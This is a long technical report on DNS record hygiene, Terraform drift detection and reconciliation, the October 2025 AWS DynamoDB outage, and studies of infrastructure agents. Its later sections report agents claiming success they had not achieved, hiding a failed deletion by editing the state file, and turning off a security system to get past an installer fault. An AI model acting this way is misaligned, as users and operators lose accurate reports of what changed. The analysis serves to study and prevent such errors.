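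*Cloudy with a Chance of Cyberattacks* (2024) describes earlier research that found over 700,000 domains pointing to unused cloud addresses. Researchers in this line of work sent test messages to each address and classed the record as dangling if nothing replied. This method can wrongly flag a working server behind a strict firewall, which doesn't reply, and miss an address that an attacker has already claimed, which probably does. An agent that tests whether a server still exists by trying to connect to it can make the same two mistakes.

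### Why a check made straight after a change can mislead

Most computers ask a resolver rather than Route 53 itself. A resolver is a server that looks up names for many users and stores the answers. Each record has a time to live (TTL), and resolvers can reuse the stored answer until it expires (Wessels, 2023, *Caching Resolution Failures*). The shop's TTL is 3,600 seconds, or one hour.

Resolvers also store the answer that a name doesn't exist. *Negative Caching of DNS Queries (DNS NCACHE)* (Andrews, 1998) set the rule for how long. A missing record has no TTL, so the lifetime comes from the domain's start-of-authority (SOA) record, which holds the domain's general settings. The lifetime is the lower of the SOA record's own TTL and its MINIMUM field. If the TTL is one hour and MINIMUM is one day, the "no such name" answer also lasts an hour.

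At noon an agent deletes the shop's record, and a quarter of an hour later someone realises that this was a mistake and has the agent restore it. Two resolvers give different answers throughout:

| Time | Record in Route 53 | Resolver A | Resolver B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:40 | Present | Fetches the address and keeps it until 12:40 | Has no copy |
| 12:00 | Deleted | Old address | Has no copy |
| 12:10 | Absent | Old address | Gets "no such name" and keeps it until 13:10 |
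| 12:15 | Restored | Address | "No such name" |
| 12:40 | Present | Fetches the address again | "No such name" |
| 13:10 | Present | Address | Fetches the address |

Customers who use resolver A never notice the deletion. If the agent checks its work through A at 12:10, it may conclude that the deletion failed. If it checks through B, it gets the right answer, but the lookup also makes B cache "no such name". Everyone who uses B then can't reach the shop until 13:10, 55 minutes after the repair. An agent can cause the same delay for a new site by looking up its name before creating the record.

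If nobody had restored the record, some resolvers could have kept the old address until 13:00, because they might have fetched it just before noon. Lowering the TTL to a minute at 11:59 wouldn't have helped, since resolvers that already had the record would have kept it for the original hour. Engineers who plan a move therefore lower the TTL first, then wait at least the length of the old TTL before changing the address.

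The agent can avoid the caches by querying Route 53's own name servers or its API. This shows the current record, but not the answer customers are getting. If the name has another record of a different type, deleting the A record produces a "no data" answer instead of "no such name". If the domain has a wildcard record, which covers any name without its own entry, the deleted name may still resolve to an address.

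The opposite mistake is possible with CNAME records. In one of Andrews's examples, a name has a CNAME record that points to a nonexistent name, and the response is still "no such name". An agent could take this as proof that it had deleted the CNAME record, when the record is still there and dangling.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a large AWS region in Virginia had an outage that began with an empty DNS record. Conventional automation was responsible, not an AI agent. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the sequence of events.

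DynamoDB is an AWS database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs in the region reach it through one name, `dynamodb.us-east-1.amazonaws.com`, which points to a large, changing set of machines called load balancers. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan of which load balancers each name should point to. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, independently put the plans into Route 53.

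Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks once that the plan is newer than the one in place. That night one Enactor passed this check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere and started a clean-up to delete much older plans. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's regional name and, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one. The clean-up then deleted the old plan because of its age, even though it was now in use, and this removed every address for the name.

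Connections to DynamoDB in the region began failing at 11:48 p.m. Pacific time. The deletion had also left the system in an inconsistent state in which no Enactor could apply a new plan, so engineers had to repair it by hand. DynamoDB itself was still there, and by 1:15 a.m., over an hour before the DNS repair was complete, temporary measures had let some of AWS's internal services connect to it again.

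Engineers restored the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., but customers regained access gradually over the next 15 minutes, as cached records expired. A customer's agent testing the connection at 2:26 could have seen it fail and started changing things that were no longer broken. Other services took much longer to recover, and AWS says the whole event ended at 2:20 p.m. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault.

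### What to check when taking a site down

A request to "take down" a site can mean hiding it, stopping it or deleting it for good. If an agent has established that the shop wants the site and its server gone permanently, it has to check each layer separately:

| Layer | What to check | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Terraform | The configuration and state file no longer list the record or the server, and a fresh plan doesn't propose either | "No changes", if Terraform never managed the server |
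| DNS record | Route 53 has no record for the name, and no other record points to the server | "No such name", if a CNAME record still exists but its target doesn't |
| Caches | The old TTL has passed since the deletion | The answer from a single resolver |
| Server | AWS lists the server's identifier as terminated, in the right account and region | A failed connection, if the server is stopped or behind a firewall |
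| Address or bucket name | No record still points to it when the shop gives it up | A page that loads, if someone else is now serving it |

AWS recommends deleting the DNS record first, waiting for its TTL to expire, then deleting the resource and looking up the name again. If someone deletes the resource sooner, an attacker could claim it while resolvers are still sending visitors there. A single Terraform apply that removes both doesn't include this wait. If the record's configuration refers to the server, Terraform deletes the record first but may delete the server seconds later. If the address is written as literal text, Terraform may delete the two in either order. So the agent should remove the record in one apply and the server in another, at least an hour later.

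To find records that already dangle, the agent has to compare them with a list of what the shop owns, because a successful lookup may lead to an attacker's resource. AWS does this for CNAME records with its inventory service. Searchlight Cyber's *Eliminating Dangling Elastic IP Takeovers with Ghostbuster* (2022) describes a tool that lists every public address in a company's AWS accounts and flags records that point to an Elastic IP outside the list. The list has to cover all the accounts. If the data team keeps a server in an account that the agent can't read, that server's record will look dangling, and deleting it would take a working service offline. For this reason, AWS suggests having a person approve each deletion.

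## Configuration drift: detecting it and reconciling it

Configuration drift often begins with a change that someone made deliberately, for a good reason, so the live system may be right and the configuration file wrong. This makes drift harder to correct than a dangling DNS record, which usually appears because someone forgot a step.

### Where drift comes from

Engineers make emergency fixes, tune settings and hunt bugs outside Terraform because Terraform is slow for such work. Yang and colleagues point out that each tuning trial takes an edit and an apply in Terraform but only a click in the console. During an incident, an engineer may run one of the provider's ready-made repair scripts, which call the cloud's API directly. These changes cause lasting drift when people forget to undo them or copy them into `main.tf`. An agent causes drift in the same way when it repairs a live resource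 directly.

Autoscaling also causes drift. If `main.tf` declares a group of two servers and AWS has raised the number to nine to handle traffic during a sale, the next ordinary apply cuts it back to two.

Provider faults can cause drift as soon as a resource is created. In an example from Abuzakuk and colleagues, a brief API problem leaves a new server without its firewall group, although Terraform reports success. A later refresh should reveal the missing group, but nobody who sees the success message has a reason to run one.

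Figures on how common drift is come mostly from companies that sell tools for detecting or fixing it, including Firefly. According to Firefly's *The agentic era widened IaC's maturity gap. Our 2026 research proves it* (2026), 48% of teams change production outside their configuration several times a week. One in five has no process for detecting or fixing drift, and only 7% can fix it automatically within an hour. People troubled by drift are probably more likely to answer Firefly's survey. Firefly's two summaries of the results are also inconsistent. The article reports that 35% of respondents tied drift to multiple costly incidents, while *The State of IaC 2026* (2026) reports that a third tied it to "a costly production incident", which could mean just one.

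The monitoring company Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* reported in 2024 that at least 38% of organisations using AWS had deployed software or taken sensitive actions by hand in a production console within a 14-day period. That doesn't measure drift directly, since some of the resources involved may never have been in a configuration file. The latest edition (2026) has no such figure. Changes outside the configuration are evidently common, but the 38% figure doesn't measure how often they do harm.

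### What each check can find

Suppose the shop's `orders` database has a firewall group that admits only the web server. At 2 a.m. one night, orders stop going through, and an engineer uses the AWS console to admit one more address, 198.51.100.7. The problem goes away and the engineer goes to bed. Several checks could find the new rule, and each has gaps:

| Check | What it finds | What it misses |
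|---|---|---|
| Refresh-only plan | Attributes of resources in the state file that have changed since the last save | Resources created outside Terraform; changes already saved to the state |
| Ordinary plan | Differences between the configuration and the resources in the state file | Undeclared resources; many settings that the configuration omits; ignored fields |
| `terraform query` | Existing resources of the types someone asks for | Types that nobody asks for or that the plug-in doesn't support |
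| Inventory scan | Resources of every type the scanner covers | Changes since the last scan |
| Audit log | Recorded API calls, with the caller and the time | Changes older than the log; faults that no call records |

A refresh-only plan compares the state file with the live resources and proposes updates only to the state file. It therefore separates drift from unapplied configuration edits, whereas an ordinary plan mixes the two. For example, an ordinary plan that proposes resizing the web server from `t3.micro` to `t3.large` looks the same whether someone edited the configuration or shrank the live server.

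Terraform's refresh checks only the resources listed in its state. In HashiCorp's drift tutorial, the reader uses the command line to replace a server's security group, which holds its firewall rules. The refresh-only plan then shows that the group identifier in the server's attributes has changed, but not that the new group is unmanaged or that it opens port 8080. Terraform also can't detect software that someone installs inside a server, according to HashiCorp's older drift guide.

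Even for a resource in Terraform's state, how the configuration is written affects what an ordinary plan shows. If the rules are inside the firewall group's block, the plan proposes removing the engineer's extra rule. If each rule has its own block, the extra rule doesn't conflict with the configuration and the plan reports no changes, though a refresh-only plan would still show that the group's list of rules had changed. HashiCorp calls this second case "state drift". Drift detection in HCP Terraform, its hosted service, does not check for it, so a team could get a clean drift report while a database port is open.

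An apply that someone runs on a laptop instead of through the team's pipeline can also escape notice. Kosli's *Detecting non-Terraform changes* explains that the state file still matches the live resources afterwards, so a plan comes back empty. That is true of a refresh-only plan, but if the person applied an edit they never committed to Git, an ordinary plan run from the committed files would propose undoing it.

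Many teams run these checks on a schedule, which introduces further gaps. If someone starts a Terraform run during a scheduled check, HCP Terraform cancels the check and waits for the next period, so a busy workspace may go unchecked. It also pauses checks after a failed run. *Drift Detection*, the manual for the competing service Scalr, describes a pause after five drift runs in a row that failed or that nobody acted on. When a dashboard shows no drift, an agent should look at when the last check finished.

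Resources that nobody declared need a different search. HashiCorp's *Import existing resources in bulk* describes `terraform query`, which searches the cloud for existing resources and can draft the blocks to import them, so Yang and colleagues' statement that Terraform can't discover undeclared resources is no longer quite true. The user has to write a separate query for each type of resource, and each query returns up to 100 results by default. The example in HashiCorp's *Terraform search and import* looks for servers with the tag value "unmanaged". A server that someone created in a hurry probably won't have that tag, so a search for undeclared servers should cover all servers and compare the results with S.

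Audit logs record the change itself, but they mix it in with many other API calls. In the largest project that Yang and colleagues tested, an average log held about 3,700 calls, of which about eight changed anything. The entries may also be out of order because AWS collects them separately from different services and regions.

### Restoring, adopting or ignoring a change

The morning after the incident, a colleague runs an ordinary plan. With the rules inside the group's block, it contains roughly this:

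```
~ resource "aws_security_group" "orders" {
    ~ ingress = [
        - {
            cidr_blocks = ["198.51.100.7/32"]
            from_port   = 5432
            to_port     = 5432
            protocol    = "tcp"
          },
      ]
  }
```

The minus sign means that Terraform will remove the rule. HashiCorp gives two ways to resolve drift: apply the plan to restore the live system to the file, or update the file to adopt the live change. The team can also tell Terraform to ignore the field. The plan would be identical in each of these cases:

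| How the rule got there | What the team should do |
|---|---|
| The engineer let in their own laptop to look at the stuck orders, then forgot to close the port | Restore |
| The service that confirms payments had moved to a new address, and the firewall was blocking it | Adopt |
| A program run by the data team keeps the list of permitted addresses up to date | Ignore the field |
| An intruder with a stolen password opened the port | Restore, and also revoke the password and check what the intruder read |

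The difference shows what Terraform would change, but the right response depends on why the rule exists and whether the shop still needs it. The audit log helps by recording which account made the change and when. That would probably identify the data team's program and might expose the intruder. The log can't show whether the rule was for the laptop or the payment service, because the same engineer made the same call from the same console in both cases. To tell those two apart, someone has to read the incident notes, find out who uses the address, or ask the engineer.

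If the team restores the configuration in the file while the payment service still needs the rule, orders stop again. If it adds a rule to the file that should have been removed, Terraform will reopen the port whenever someone closes it by hand. Flux (by default) and Argo CD (with self-healing enabled) always restore the configuration in Git, which is safe only if urgent fixes reach Git quickly.

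Adopting a change to an existing setting usually takes one edit to the configuration, after which the next plan should show no changes. Adopting a new resource takes a configuration block and an import. In HashiCorp's tutorial, the reader writes blocks for the new firewall group and its rule, then imports both. The out-of-band command-line change had also detached the group that allowed remote login, so the reader lists both groups in the server's block and runs apply to reattach the old one. This keeps the new group and restores the old one, whereas accepting or rejecting the whole change would have left one of the two ports closed.

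The third option, `ignore_changes`, suits the autoscaling group because it lets AWS vary the number of servers without Terraform reversing the change. But Terraform still uses the configured value when it creates a resource, as HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* explains. If Terraform has to replace the group, the new one starts with the two servers specified in the file, even if the old one had nine.

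Ignoring a field also stops deliberate edits. If an agent changes the ignored number from two to five in `main.tf`, the apply succeeds but the number of running servers stays the same. With the keyword `all`, Terraform ignores every attribute, so it can create and destroy the resource but never update it. In the firewall example, ignoring `ingress` would hide every later change to the group's inbound rules from ordinary plans, including changes made by an intruder. According to Scalr, a refresh-only run still shows changes to ignored fields, so a team that uses `ignore_changes` should run one from time to time.

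### NSync: adopting drift automatically

Yang and colleagues built NSync, an agent that updates Terraform files to match changes made outside Terraform. It identifies those changes from CloudTrail, AWS's audit log, after discarding read-only calls and removing repeated attempts, request IDs and timestamps.

A language model then labels each remaining call as creating, deleting, updating, attaching or detaching something. The calls' names are a poor guide, since `CreateTags` updates an existing resource and `RunInstances` creates a server. The shop's 2 a.m. change would appear as `AuthorizeSecurityGroupIngress`, which NSync should label as an update to the existing firewall group.

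Next, NSync works out which changes are still in effect at the end of the log. If a resource was created and still exists, it keeps only the creation, since it can look up the settings later. For a deleted resource, it keeps only the deletion. Matching attachments and detachments cancel out. Yang and colleagues call this inferring intent, but the output lists only the lasting changes, without the reasons for them.

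The agent then edits the configuration. It can't test a draft by applying it, because that would change production. The output of `terraform plan` is awkward feedback because it is computed from the old file as if that were correct, so it shows how to undo the changes the agent is supposed to record. NSync instead has a read-only tool called `drift_report`, which lists only the resources that still differ and where the files declare them. Another tool, `self_critique`, makes the agent review all its edits so far. After a successful run, the agent can save lessons in a text file for that project. One lesson is that Terraform disables a certain kind of scheduled rule with `is_enabled = false`, while the API uses `state = "DISABLED"`.

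The evaluation of NSync used 372 drift scenarios in five public Terraform projects of 47 to 1,930 resources each. Most scenarios came from AWS's instructions for routine operations, such as switching on monitoring for servers. The baseline was an agent with the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ordinary tools for editing files and running commands.

| | Baseline agent | NSync without stored lessons | NSync with stored lessons |
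|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on a single attempt (pass@1) | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| At least one of three attempts correct (pass@3) | 0.71 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Average tokens processed | 0.69 million | 0.40 million | 0.47 million |

The single-attempt figures are closer to what a team would experience, because the researchers had an answer key to pick out the correct attempt and a team wouldn't. A team can run a plan on each of three drafts, but the plan won't show that a draft omits a server someone created in the console.

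Most of the gain seems to come from `drift_report`. On one of the five projects, removing that tool cut the pass@3 score from 0.98 to 0.60, barely above the baseline's 0.57. Removing `self_critique` cut the score to 0.81, while removing the step that condenses the log left it at 0.98 and only raised the cost. The baseline also received the log of changes, so the comparison doesn't show how much audit logs help an agent that would otherwise have none. The evidence for stored lessons is weaker because, although they raised the average, the single-attempt score on one project fell from 0.70 to 0.65.

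The baseline's context filled up with long plan outputs, and it sometimes concluded that applying the current configuration would fix the drift. Applying it would have undone the change the baseline was meant to record. An agent is liable to make this mistake whenever it treats a plan as advice, because a plan always shows how to make the live system match the file.

In some real cases, though, undoing the change would be right. The test couldn't count that as correct because NSync treats every change as one to keep. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and leave distinguishing changes to keep from changes to revert for future work. In the firewall example, NSync would write both the payment service's rule and the intruder's into `main.tf`, so its output is a draft that needs review by someone who knows why the change happened.

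The way the researchers injected the drift also limits what the tests cover. A language model turned each scenario into an altered copy of the project's configuration, and the researchers kept the copies that deployed successfully. They applied each altered copy from a separate Terraform workspace so that the original state file didn't include the changes. This gave them an answer key and made the tests repeatable, but it also meant that Terraform could express every change and that each one was a finished, working design. An engineer making an urgent fix at night may open three ports before finding the right one, leave a repair half done, or change something that the provider's plug-in doesn't support. The tests don't measure how well NSync handles drift of this kind.

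Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released in early 2025, and current models would probably score higher with either set of tools. Finding out why someone made a change would still be necessary with a better model, because neither the configuration nor the API calls contain the reason.

### RIVA: checking each property twice

NSync assumes that its tools return correct results. RIVA, by Abuzakuk and colleagues, is designed for tools that don't, such as the monitoring tools described earlier that returned empty text without an error. In RIVA, one agent goes through the properties the system should have, and a second agent writes and runs a command to check each one. A shared history records every command, its result and a short interpretation. The first agent can reach a conclusion about a property only after at least two different tools have checked it.

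For example, an agent can read a program's logs through the benchmark's log tool or open the log files directly inside the container. A fault that breaks one route probably won't break the other. If the logs differ, the agent has a reason to suspect a tool before it reports drift.

The evaluation uses AIOpsLab, a Microsoft Research benchmark that deploys small cloud applications and injects faults for the agent to notice, locate or explain. It doesn't test drift directly, because no task asks the agent to compare a Terraform file with live resources. The researchers call the benchmark too restrictive and want one closer to real infrastructure as code. They ran each task five times with the open model gpt-oss:120b, both with working tools and with either the log tool or the metrics tool returning nothing. The baseline was ReAct, a common design in which a single agent alternates between reasoning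 and running commands.

| Average success rate | All tools working | Log tool empty | Metrics tool empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 28.0% | 25.9% | 28.6% |
| RIVA, one tool per property | 27.7% | 24.8% | 29.0% |
| RIVA, two tools per property | 43.8% | 46.7% | 53.3% |
| RIVA, three tools per property | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Abuzakuk and colleagues summarise the faulty-tool results by averaging the last two columns, which gives 27.3% for ReAct and 50.0% for RIVA. They describe RIVA's higher score as recovering accuracy, but the faulty tools had lowered ReAct's accuracy by less than one percentage point on average, so there was little to recover. Over all the tasks, the experiment shows that RIVA is better at diagnosing faults in general, but it is weaker evidence that RIVA withstands faulty tools.

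Oddly, RIVA also did better with a faulty tool than with working ones. ReAct had a similar result, with its success at noticing faults rising from 50% to 62.5% when the log tool was empty. The researchers partly explain this by noting that logs are long and can mislead an agent, so without them ReAct turned to the shorter metrics. That can't explain why RIVA scored best when the metrics were missing. Faulty tools also didn't help with every kind of task, since RIVA's success at locating faults fell from 40% to 20%.

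Chance probably explains part of the difference. RIVA's three averages would fit counts as small as 7 in 16, 7 in 15 and 8 in 15, and with counts that small, one or two runs would account for the whole difference. The real counts may be larger, but the table of averages gives no margins of error, so it doesn't show that breaking a tool helps.

When the tools work correctly, RIVA's improvement appears to come more from requiring a second tool per property than from dividing the labour between two agents, which the researchers credit for most of it. With one tool per property, RIVA still has two agents but does no better than ReAct. Requiring a third tool reduced the score to zero, because the benchmark rarely offered three different ways to check the same property and the agent kept trying until it ran out of steps. In a real system, an agent that can't find enough ways to check a property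 should report what it found and how many checks support it.

Checking Terraform's result with a second tool doesn't help if both tools share the same mistake. If Terraform is set to the wrong region, as in HashiCorp's *Use refresh-only mode to sync Terraform state*, an `aws` command with the same setting won't find the server either, and will appear to confirm that it is gone. A better second check would look up the server's identifier in the region where Terraform created it.

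## Changing the file but not the system, and the system but not the file

An agent that operates the shop can leave the file and the live system mismatched in four ways. It can edit the file and report that the system has changed, or repair the system without updating the file. It can also alter a record so that a mismatch no longer shows, or treat an old record as current. Researchers have measured some of these mistakes, but mostly in programming and server administration rather than in Terraform.

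### Editing the file and reporting a changed system

Suppose a manager asks an agent to protect the `orders` database from accidental deletion. AWS has a setting for this, so the agent adds `deletion_protection = true` to the block in `main.tf` and runs:

```
terraform validate
git commit -am "Protect the orders database from deletion"
git push
```

All three commands succeed, and the agent reports that nobody can now delete the database by accident. But none of them changes anything at AWS, where the setting is still off. If the shop's pipeline applies every change that reaches Git, the report will be true within minutes. If an engineer has to run `apply` by hand, the setting may stay off for weeks, and a mistaken deletion would still go through. The agent can't tell from `main.tf` whether the shop applies changes automatically or by hand.

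Agents may be prone to changing the file but not the live system because the edited file is easier to check. An agent can read the new line back after the edit, but it must run a separate query to see the live setting, and nothing prompts it to do so. The success messages from `validate` and `push` are also accurate, but they confirm only that the files are consistent and that Git has them. This explanation is conjecture, and nobody seems to have tested it, for example by showing agents the live value next to the file.

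There also appears to be no published case of an agent making this mistake with Terraform. The closest documented case is from Yang, He and colleagues (2026). *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* compares agents' reports with the logs of real programming sessions. In one session, an agent pushed a fix and reported that production was "deployed and healthy". The health check had passed, but for an older version of the program, which was still running. The new build hadn't started.

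In another session, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see everything. The page asked for 100 results each time, so the new default never applied. A deployed change can have no effect if another setting overrides it.

Yang, He and colleagues also checked 435 work reports from randomly chosen sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them, or 37%. The 37% covers every kind of wrong claim, including miscounted files and mistaken explanations of bugs. They also categorized a separate set of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. In 56 of these, the agent had taken a real edit or a partial check as proof that something worked. In 12, it had credited work or results to the wrong version. Both groups resemble the database example, but the set includes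 only errors that users noticed, so the counts don't show how common such errors are in all work.

A second measurement comes from customer-service tests, where an agent can claim to have issued a refund that isn't in the database. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examined 9,876 test runs by eight model families. The agent ended by claiming success in 45% of failed airline runs and 47% of failed shop runs. In telephone support, where the simulated customer could check the result, it did so in 3% of failed runs. This suggests that a second party with its own view of the system helps, though Advani notes that more such settings are needed to show that this caused the difference. Because most runs succeeded, false claims of success made up 6% of all runs.

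### Repairing the system and leaving the file

When checkout slows down during a sale, an agent might run two commands, the first of them on the web server itself:

```
sudo sysctl -w net.core.somaxconn=4096

aws rds modify-db-instance \
  --db-instance-identifier the-database-identifier \
  --db-instance-class db.t3.large --apply-immediately
```

The `sysctl -w` command lets more incoming connections queue, and the second change moves the database to a larger machine. Checkout speeds up, so the agent is right to report that the shop is working again. But `sysctl -w` changes only the running system, so the old limit returns when the server restarts. `main.tf` still lists the database as `db.t3.micro`, so the next apply will propose shrinking it. By default, Terraform's AWS plug-in leaves that kind of change to the database's weekly maintenance window, so checkout may slow down again days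 after the apply, when few people would connect the two.

To make the repair last, the agent has to write the new database size into `main.tf` and the connection limit into a settings file that the server reads when it starts. That file disappears if Terraform replaces the server, so the agent should also add the limit to the disk image or start-up script that Terraform uses to build new servers.

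Agents probably stop early because they see a healthy signal right after the live command, while the restart or apply that undoes the repair comes later, often after the agent has finished. This too is conjecture, although researchers have measured how often repairs fail to last.

Many tests of operations agents stop checking once the live system looks healthy. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) points out that the AIOpsLab benchmark accepts a repair if every service is up afterwards, and ITBench accepts it when the alert clears. The two commands above would get full marks on both. Of the six other live-system benchmarks in the paper's comparison, only InfraBench checks a repair again after a wait or a restart.

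Fu and colleagues built a stricter test, with 20 tasks on Kubernetes clusters. After the agent finishes, the test keeps traffic running for three minutes to see whether the service stays healthy. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again, and checks that the repair is still in place. The best agent passed 64.3% of its attempts. Some failures were repairs that worked when the agent declared them finished but stopped working later. Wrong diagnoses and unsafe repairs also lower the pass rate, so it doesn't measure how often repairs stop working.

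### Editing the record to silence a mismatch

After the summer sale, the shop asks an agent to delete the storage bucket that holds the sale photos. The agent deletes the bucket's block from `main.tf` and runs:

```
terraform apply                          # error: the bucket is not empty
terraform state rm aws_s3_bucket.sale    # one resource instance removed
terraform apply                          # no changes
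```

AWS normally won't delete a bucket that still contains files. The second command removes the bucket from Terraform's state, so the last apply has nothing to delete and the photos stay online. The shop was better off with the error because it showed that the bucket still existed, and no later plan will list the bucket.

Kubernetes has a similar shortcut. A finalizer is a note on a stored object that makes Kubernetes keep the object until a controller has cleaned up something else, such as a load balancer at AWS. If that clean-up fails, the object stays in the "Terminating" state. An agent can get rid of it by deleting the note:

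```
kubectl patch service web --type=merge \
  -p '{"metadata":{"finalizers":null}}'
```

The object disappears, but the load balancer may keep running and costing money.

Both commands have legitimate uses. Engineers can have good reasons to stop tracking a resource, and they delete finalizers when the load balancer is already gone but the controller has not detected that. The agent's mistake is to report that it has deleted the bucket or the load balancer.

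There appears to be no published case of an agent editing a state file to hide a failed deletion, and no measurement of how often agents do this. There is reason to expect it, because an agent can satisfy a request such as "get the plan clean" in two ways. It can deal with the live resource, which may mean emptying a bucket or asking for more permissions, or it can edit the state file, which takes one command. After the edit, the agent sees only success messages.

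### Reading an old record as the present state

Suppose someone stopped the shop's web server in the AWS console last night and started it again. Unless the server has a reserved address, AWS gives it a new one. An agent that needs the address for a DNS record has two ways to get it, if `main.tf` defines an output called `web_ip`:

```
terraform output -raw web_ip
# 203.0.113.10

aws ec2 describe-instances --instance-ids i-abcd1234 \
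  --query 'Reservations[].Instances[].PublicIpAddress'
# 203.0.113.57
```

`terraform output` is shorter, but it gives the value Terraform last saved, with no date and no warning that it may be out of date. An agent that copies this value into the DNS record will send the shop's customers to an address that may now belong to someone else. Handover notes, old tickets and the agent's own earlier messages can be out of date in the same way.

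This mistake has the most direct evidence of the four, though the evidence again comes from programming. In one session that Yang, He and colleagues studied, an agent pushed a fix and reported that it was "already on that PR" (a pull request, or proposal to merge changes into the main code). Someone had merged the pull request more than an hour before the agent wrote the fix, so the merged code didn't contain it.

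Some agents keep notes between tasks, and these can also go out of date. *StateWise* (Peng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 programming sessions for this problem. A model picked out 60 possible cases in which an agent had acted on an old fact despite evidence against it, and 40 remained after a check of the cited messages and their order. The paper describes these as candidates because one can't prove from a log that the old fact caused the action.

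They then built 150 test cases to measure the effect. In the main example, the agent's notes record that a branch of the code is unprotected, but the team has since protected it. The agent therefore proposes overwriting the branch's history, which the rules now forbid. With wrong notes like this one, an ordinary agent got 38.7% of the cases right, while the researchers' own system, StateWise, got 93.3%. StateWise changes or removes one note at a time to see whether the agent's plan changes, then checks the notes that affect the plan by running read-only commands or asking the developer. The researchers made the notes wrong on purpose, so the 38.7% shows how much damage a wrong note can do but not how often agents have one.

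Agents also mistake outdated information for current information within a single task. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) describes a test in which an agent reads an altered file and forms an answer, and the test software then restores the original file. The most common failure was to repeat the first answer. The cause is clearer here than for the other mistakes, because the old text is still in the conversation and nothing marks it as out of date. Warnings helped only some of the time. Replacing the old text or making the agent read the file again worked better.

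### InfraBench: repairs that work, last and leave nothing behind

Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested whether agents finish a repair or only make the symptom go away. The study covers 15 pairings of a harness, such as Claude Code, with a model. Each pairing tries 12 server-administration tasks three times. The agents have full administrator rights, typically 30 minutes and no human help. Hidden checks then test the result, and the researchers sort these into three groups:

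| Check | What it tests | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The immediate repair works | 89.0% (842 of 946) |
| Durability | It survives a restart, or the next run of the tool that manages the settings | 75.0% (87 of 116) |
| Clean-up | No leftover files, markers or wrong settings remain | 35.2% (119 of 338) |

One task closely resembles a live repair that the next apply undoes. It uses Slurm, which distributes jobs across a computing cluster, and Puppet, which makes each machine's settings match a central description. At the start, the cluster can't run six jobs at once. A setting called `MaxJobCount` is 2 instead of 10,000, and an extra settings file deprives Slurm's program of resources on the machines that run the jobs. An agent can correct both by hand and get the six jobs to run. But the central description still contains bad settings, which Puppet restores at its next run,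 and the extra file can come back when a machine reboots. The test therefore reboots the machines, forces a Puppet run and tries the six jobs again.

This task also supplies most of the clean-up checks, which vary in importance. Some test whether `MaxJobCount` is still 2 on one of the machines, which could cause trouble later. Others test for spare copies of default settings files that a package manager left behind and Slurm doesn't read. No pairing removed those copies. Assuming every check for them failed, agents passed about 62% of the other Slurm clean-up checks, compared with 39% of all the clean-up checks in that task. The headline clean-up figure therefore understates how well agents cleaned up consequential settings.

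It is also unclear whether anyone told the agents to clean up. Gao and colleagues describe the leftovers in one place as something "the task asks them to remove" and in another as part of an implicit obligation. The difference matters because ignoring an explicit request is a worse mistake than failing to guess an unstated one. This task isn't among the public ones they list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, so readers can't check its instructions there.

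A second task shows that agents can miss a setting when it isn't where they look. The task involved Ceph, a system that spreads data over many disks. Agents repaired the visible layout of the disks but missed a setting in Ceph's internal database that slows recovery on individual disks. Of the 15 pairings, 12 missed hidden entries of this kind in at least one attempt.

The Pelican task, based on a real incident at a university computing centre, tests whether agents verify a status label. Pelican is software for sharing research data between institutions, and a central registry records which data servers clients may trust. When someone rebuilt one server, it got a new cryptographic key, but the registry still held the old one, so clients couldn't fetch any data. Some agents saw the status "approved" in the registry and reported success without comparing the key there with the one the server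 was now using. The label presumably dated from before the rebuild, so these agents mistook an old record for the current state.

Other agents corrected the key but cut off a neighbouring machine in the process, so clients still couldn't get the data. The strongest agents restored access and usually passed 14 of the 15 checks, but they left a marker in the incident log that showed the problem as still open. Agents passed only 1 of 34 checks for this marker. An operator who reads the log would investigate a fault that no longer exists.

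A few attempts went wrong in ways that resemble editing a record to hide a mismatch. Two put the old key back into the registry, undoing their own progress, and two others edited the registry's database directly instead of going through its software. The comparison is loose, because the registry's record is part of the live system and correcting it properly was the right repair. In a different task, five pairings got past a bug in Ceph's installer by switching off a security system on every machine. This removed the obstacle without fixing the fault, which makes it more plausible that an agent would drop a resource from the state file because it couldn't delete it. Such actions were rare, though. A model reviewed 9,351 of the agents' commands and flagged 76 as dangerous.

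The three percentages in the table are hard to compare because they come from different tasks. The durability checks cover only the Slurm task and one about a file server's disks, and the clean-up checks cover only Slurm and Pelican. Part of the fall from 89.0% to 35.2% may reflect how hard those last two tasks are. The 338 clean-up checks come from at most 90 attempts, since a single attempt at the Slurm task counts eight times. The researchers also sorted the checks by keywords in their names, so a `MaxJobCount` of 2 counts as a clean-up failure even though it limits how many jobs the cluster can run.

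The benchmark doesn't cover the shop's situation directly. Its tasks run on physical machines, virtual machines and containers at a research facility, not on a managed cloud such as AWS, and none uses Terraform. Puppet is the nearest equivalent, but it corrects settings inside a machine and has no state file that an agent could edit or misread. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would have an agent repair a live AWS resource and then run `terraform apply` from the team's files to see whether the repair survives.

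## What a request to remove, delete or clean up can mean

A request to delete something can have more than one meaning, so an agent can run the right command, check every layer afterwards and still delete something its user wanted to keep. If an engineer asks it to get rid of "the database", the engineer could mean the block in `main.tf`, the binding in the state file, the running database or the orders stored in it.

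Linguists call this metonymy, which means naming one thing to refer to another connected with it, as when someone says the kettle is boiling and means the water. *Transfers of Meaning* (Nunberg, 1995) gives an example of a form of metonymy called deferred reference. A customer hands a car key to a parking attendant and says, "This is parked out back." Nunberg argues that "this" refers to the car because it would be natural for the customer to add that it may not start, but odd to add that it only fits the left front door.

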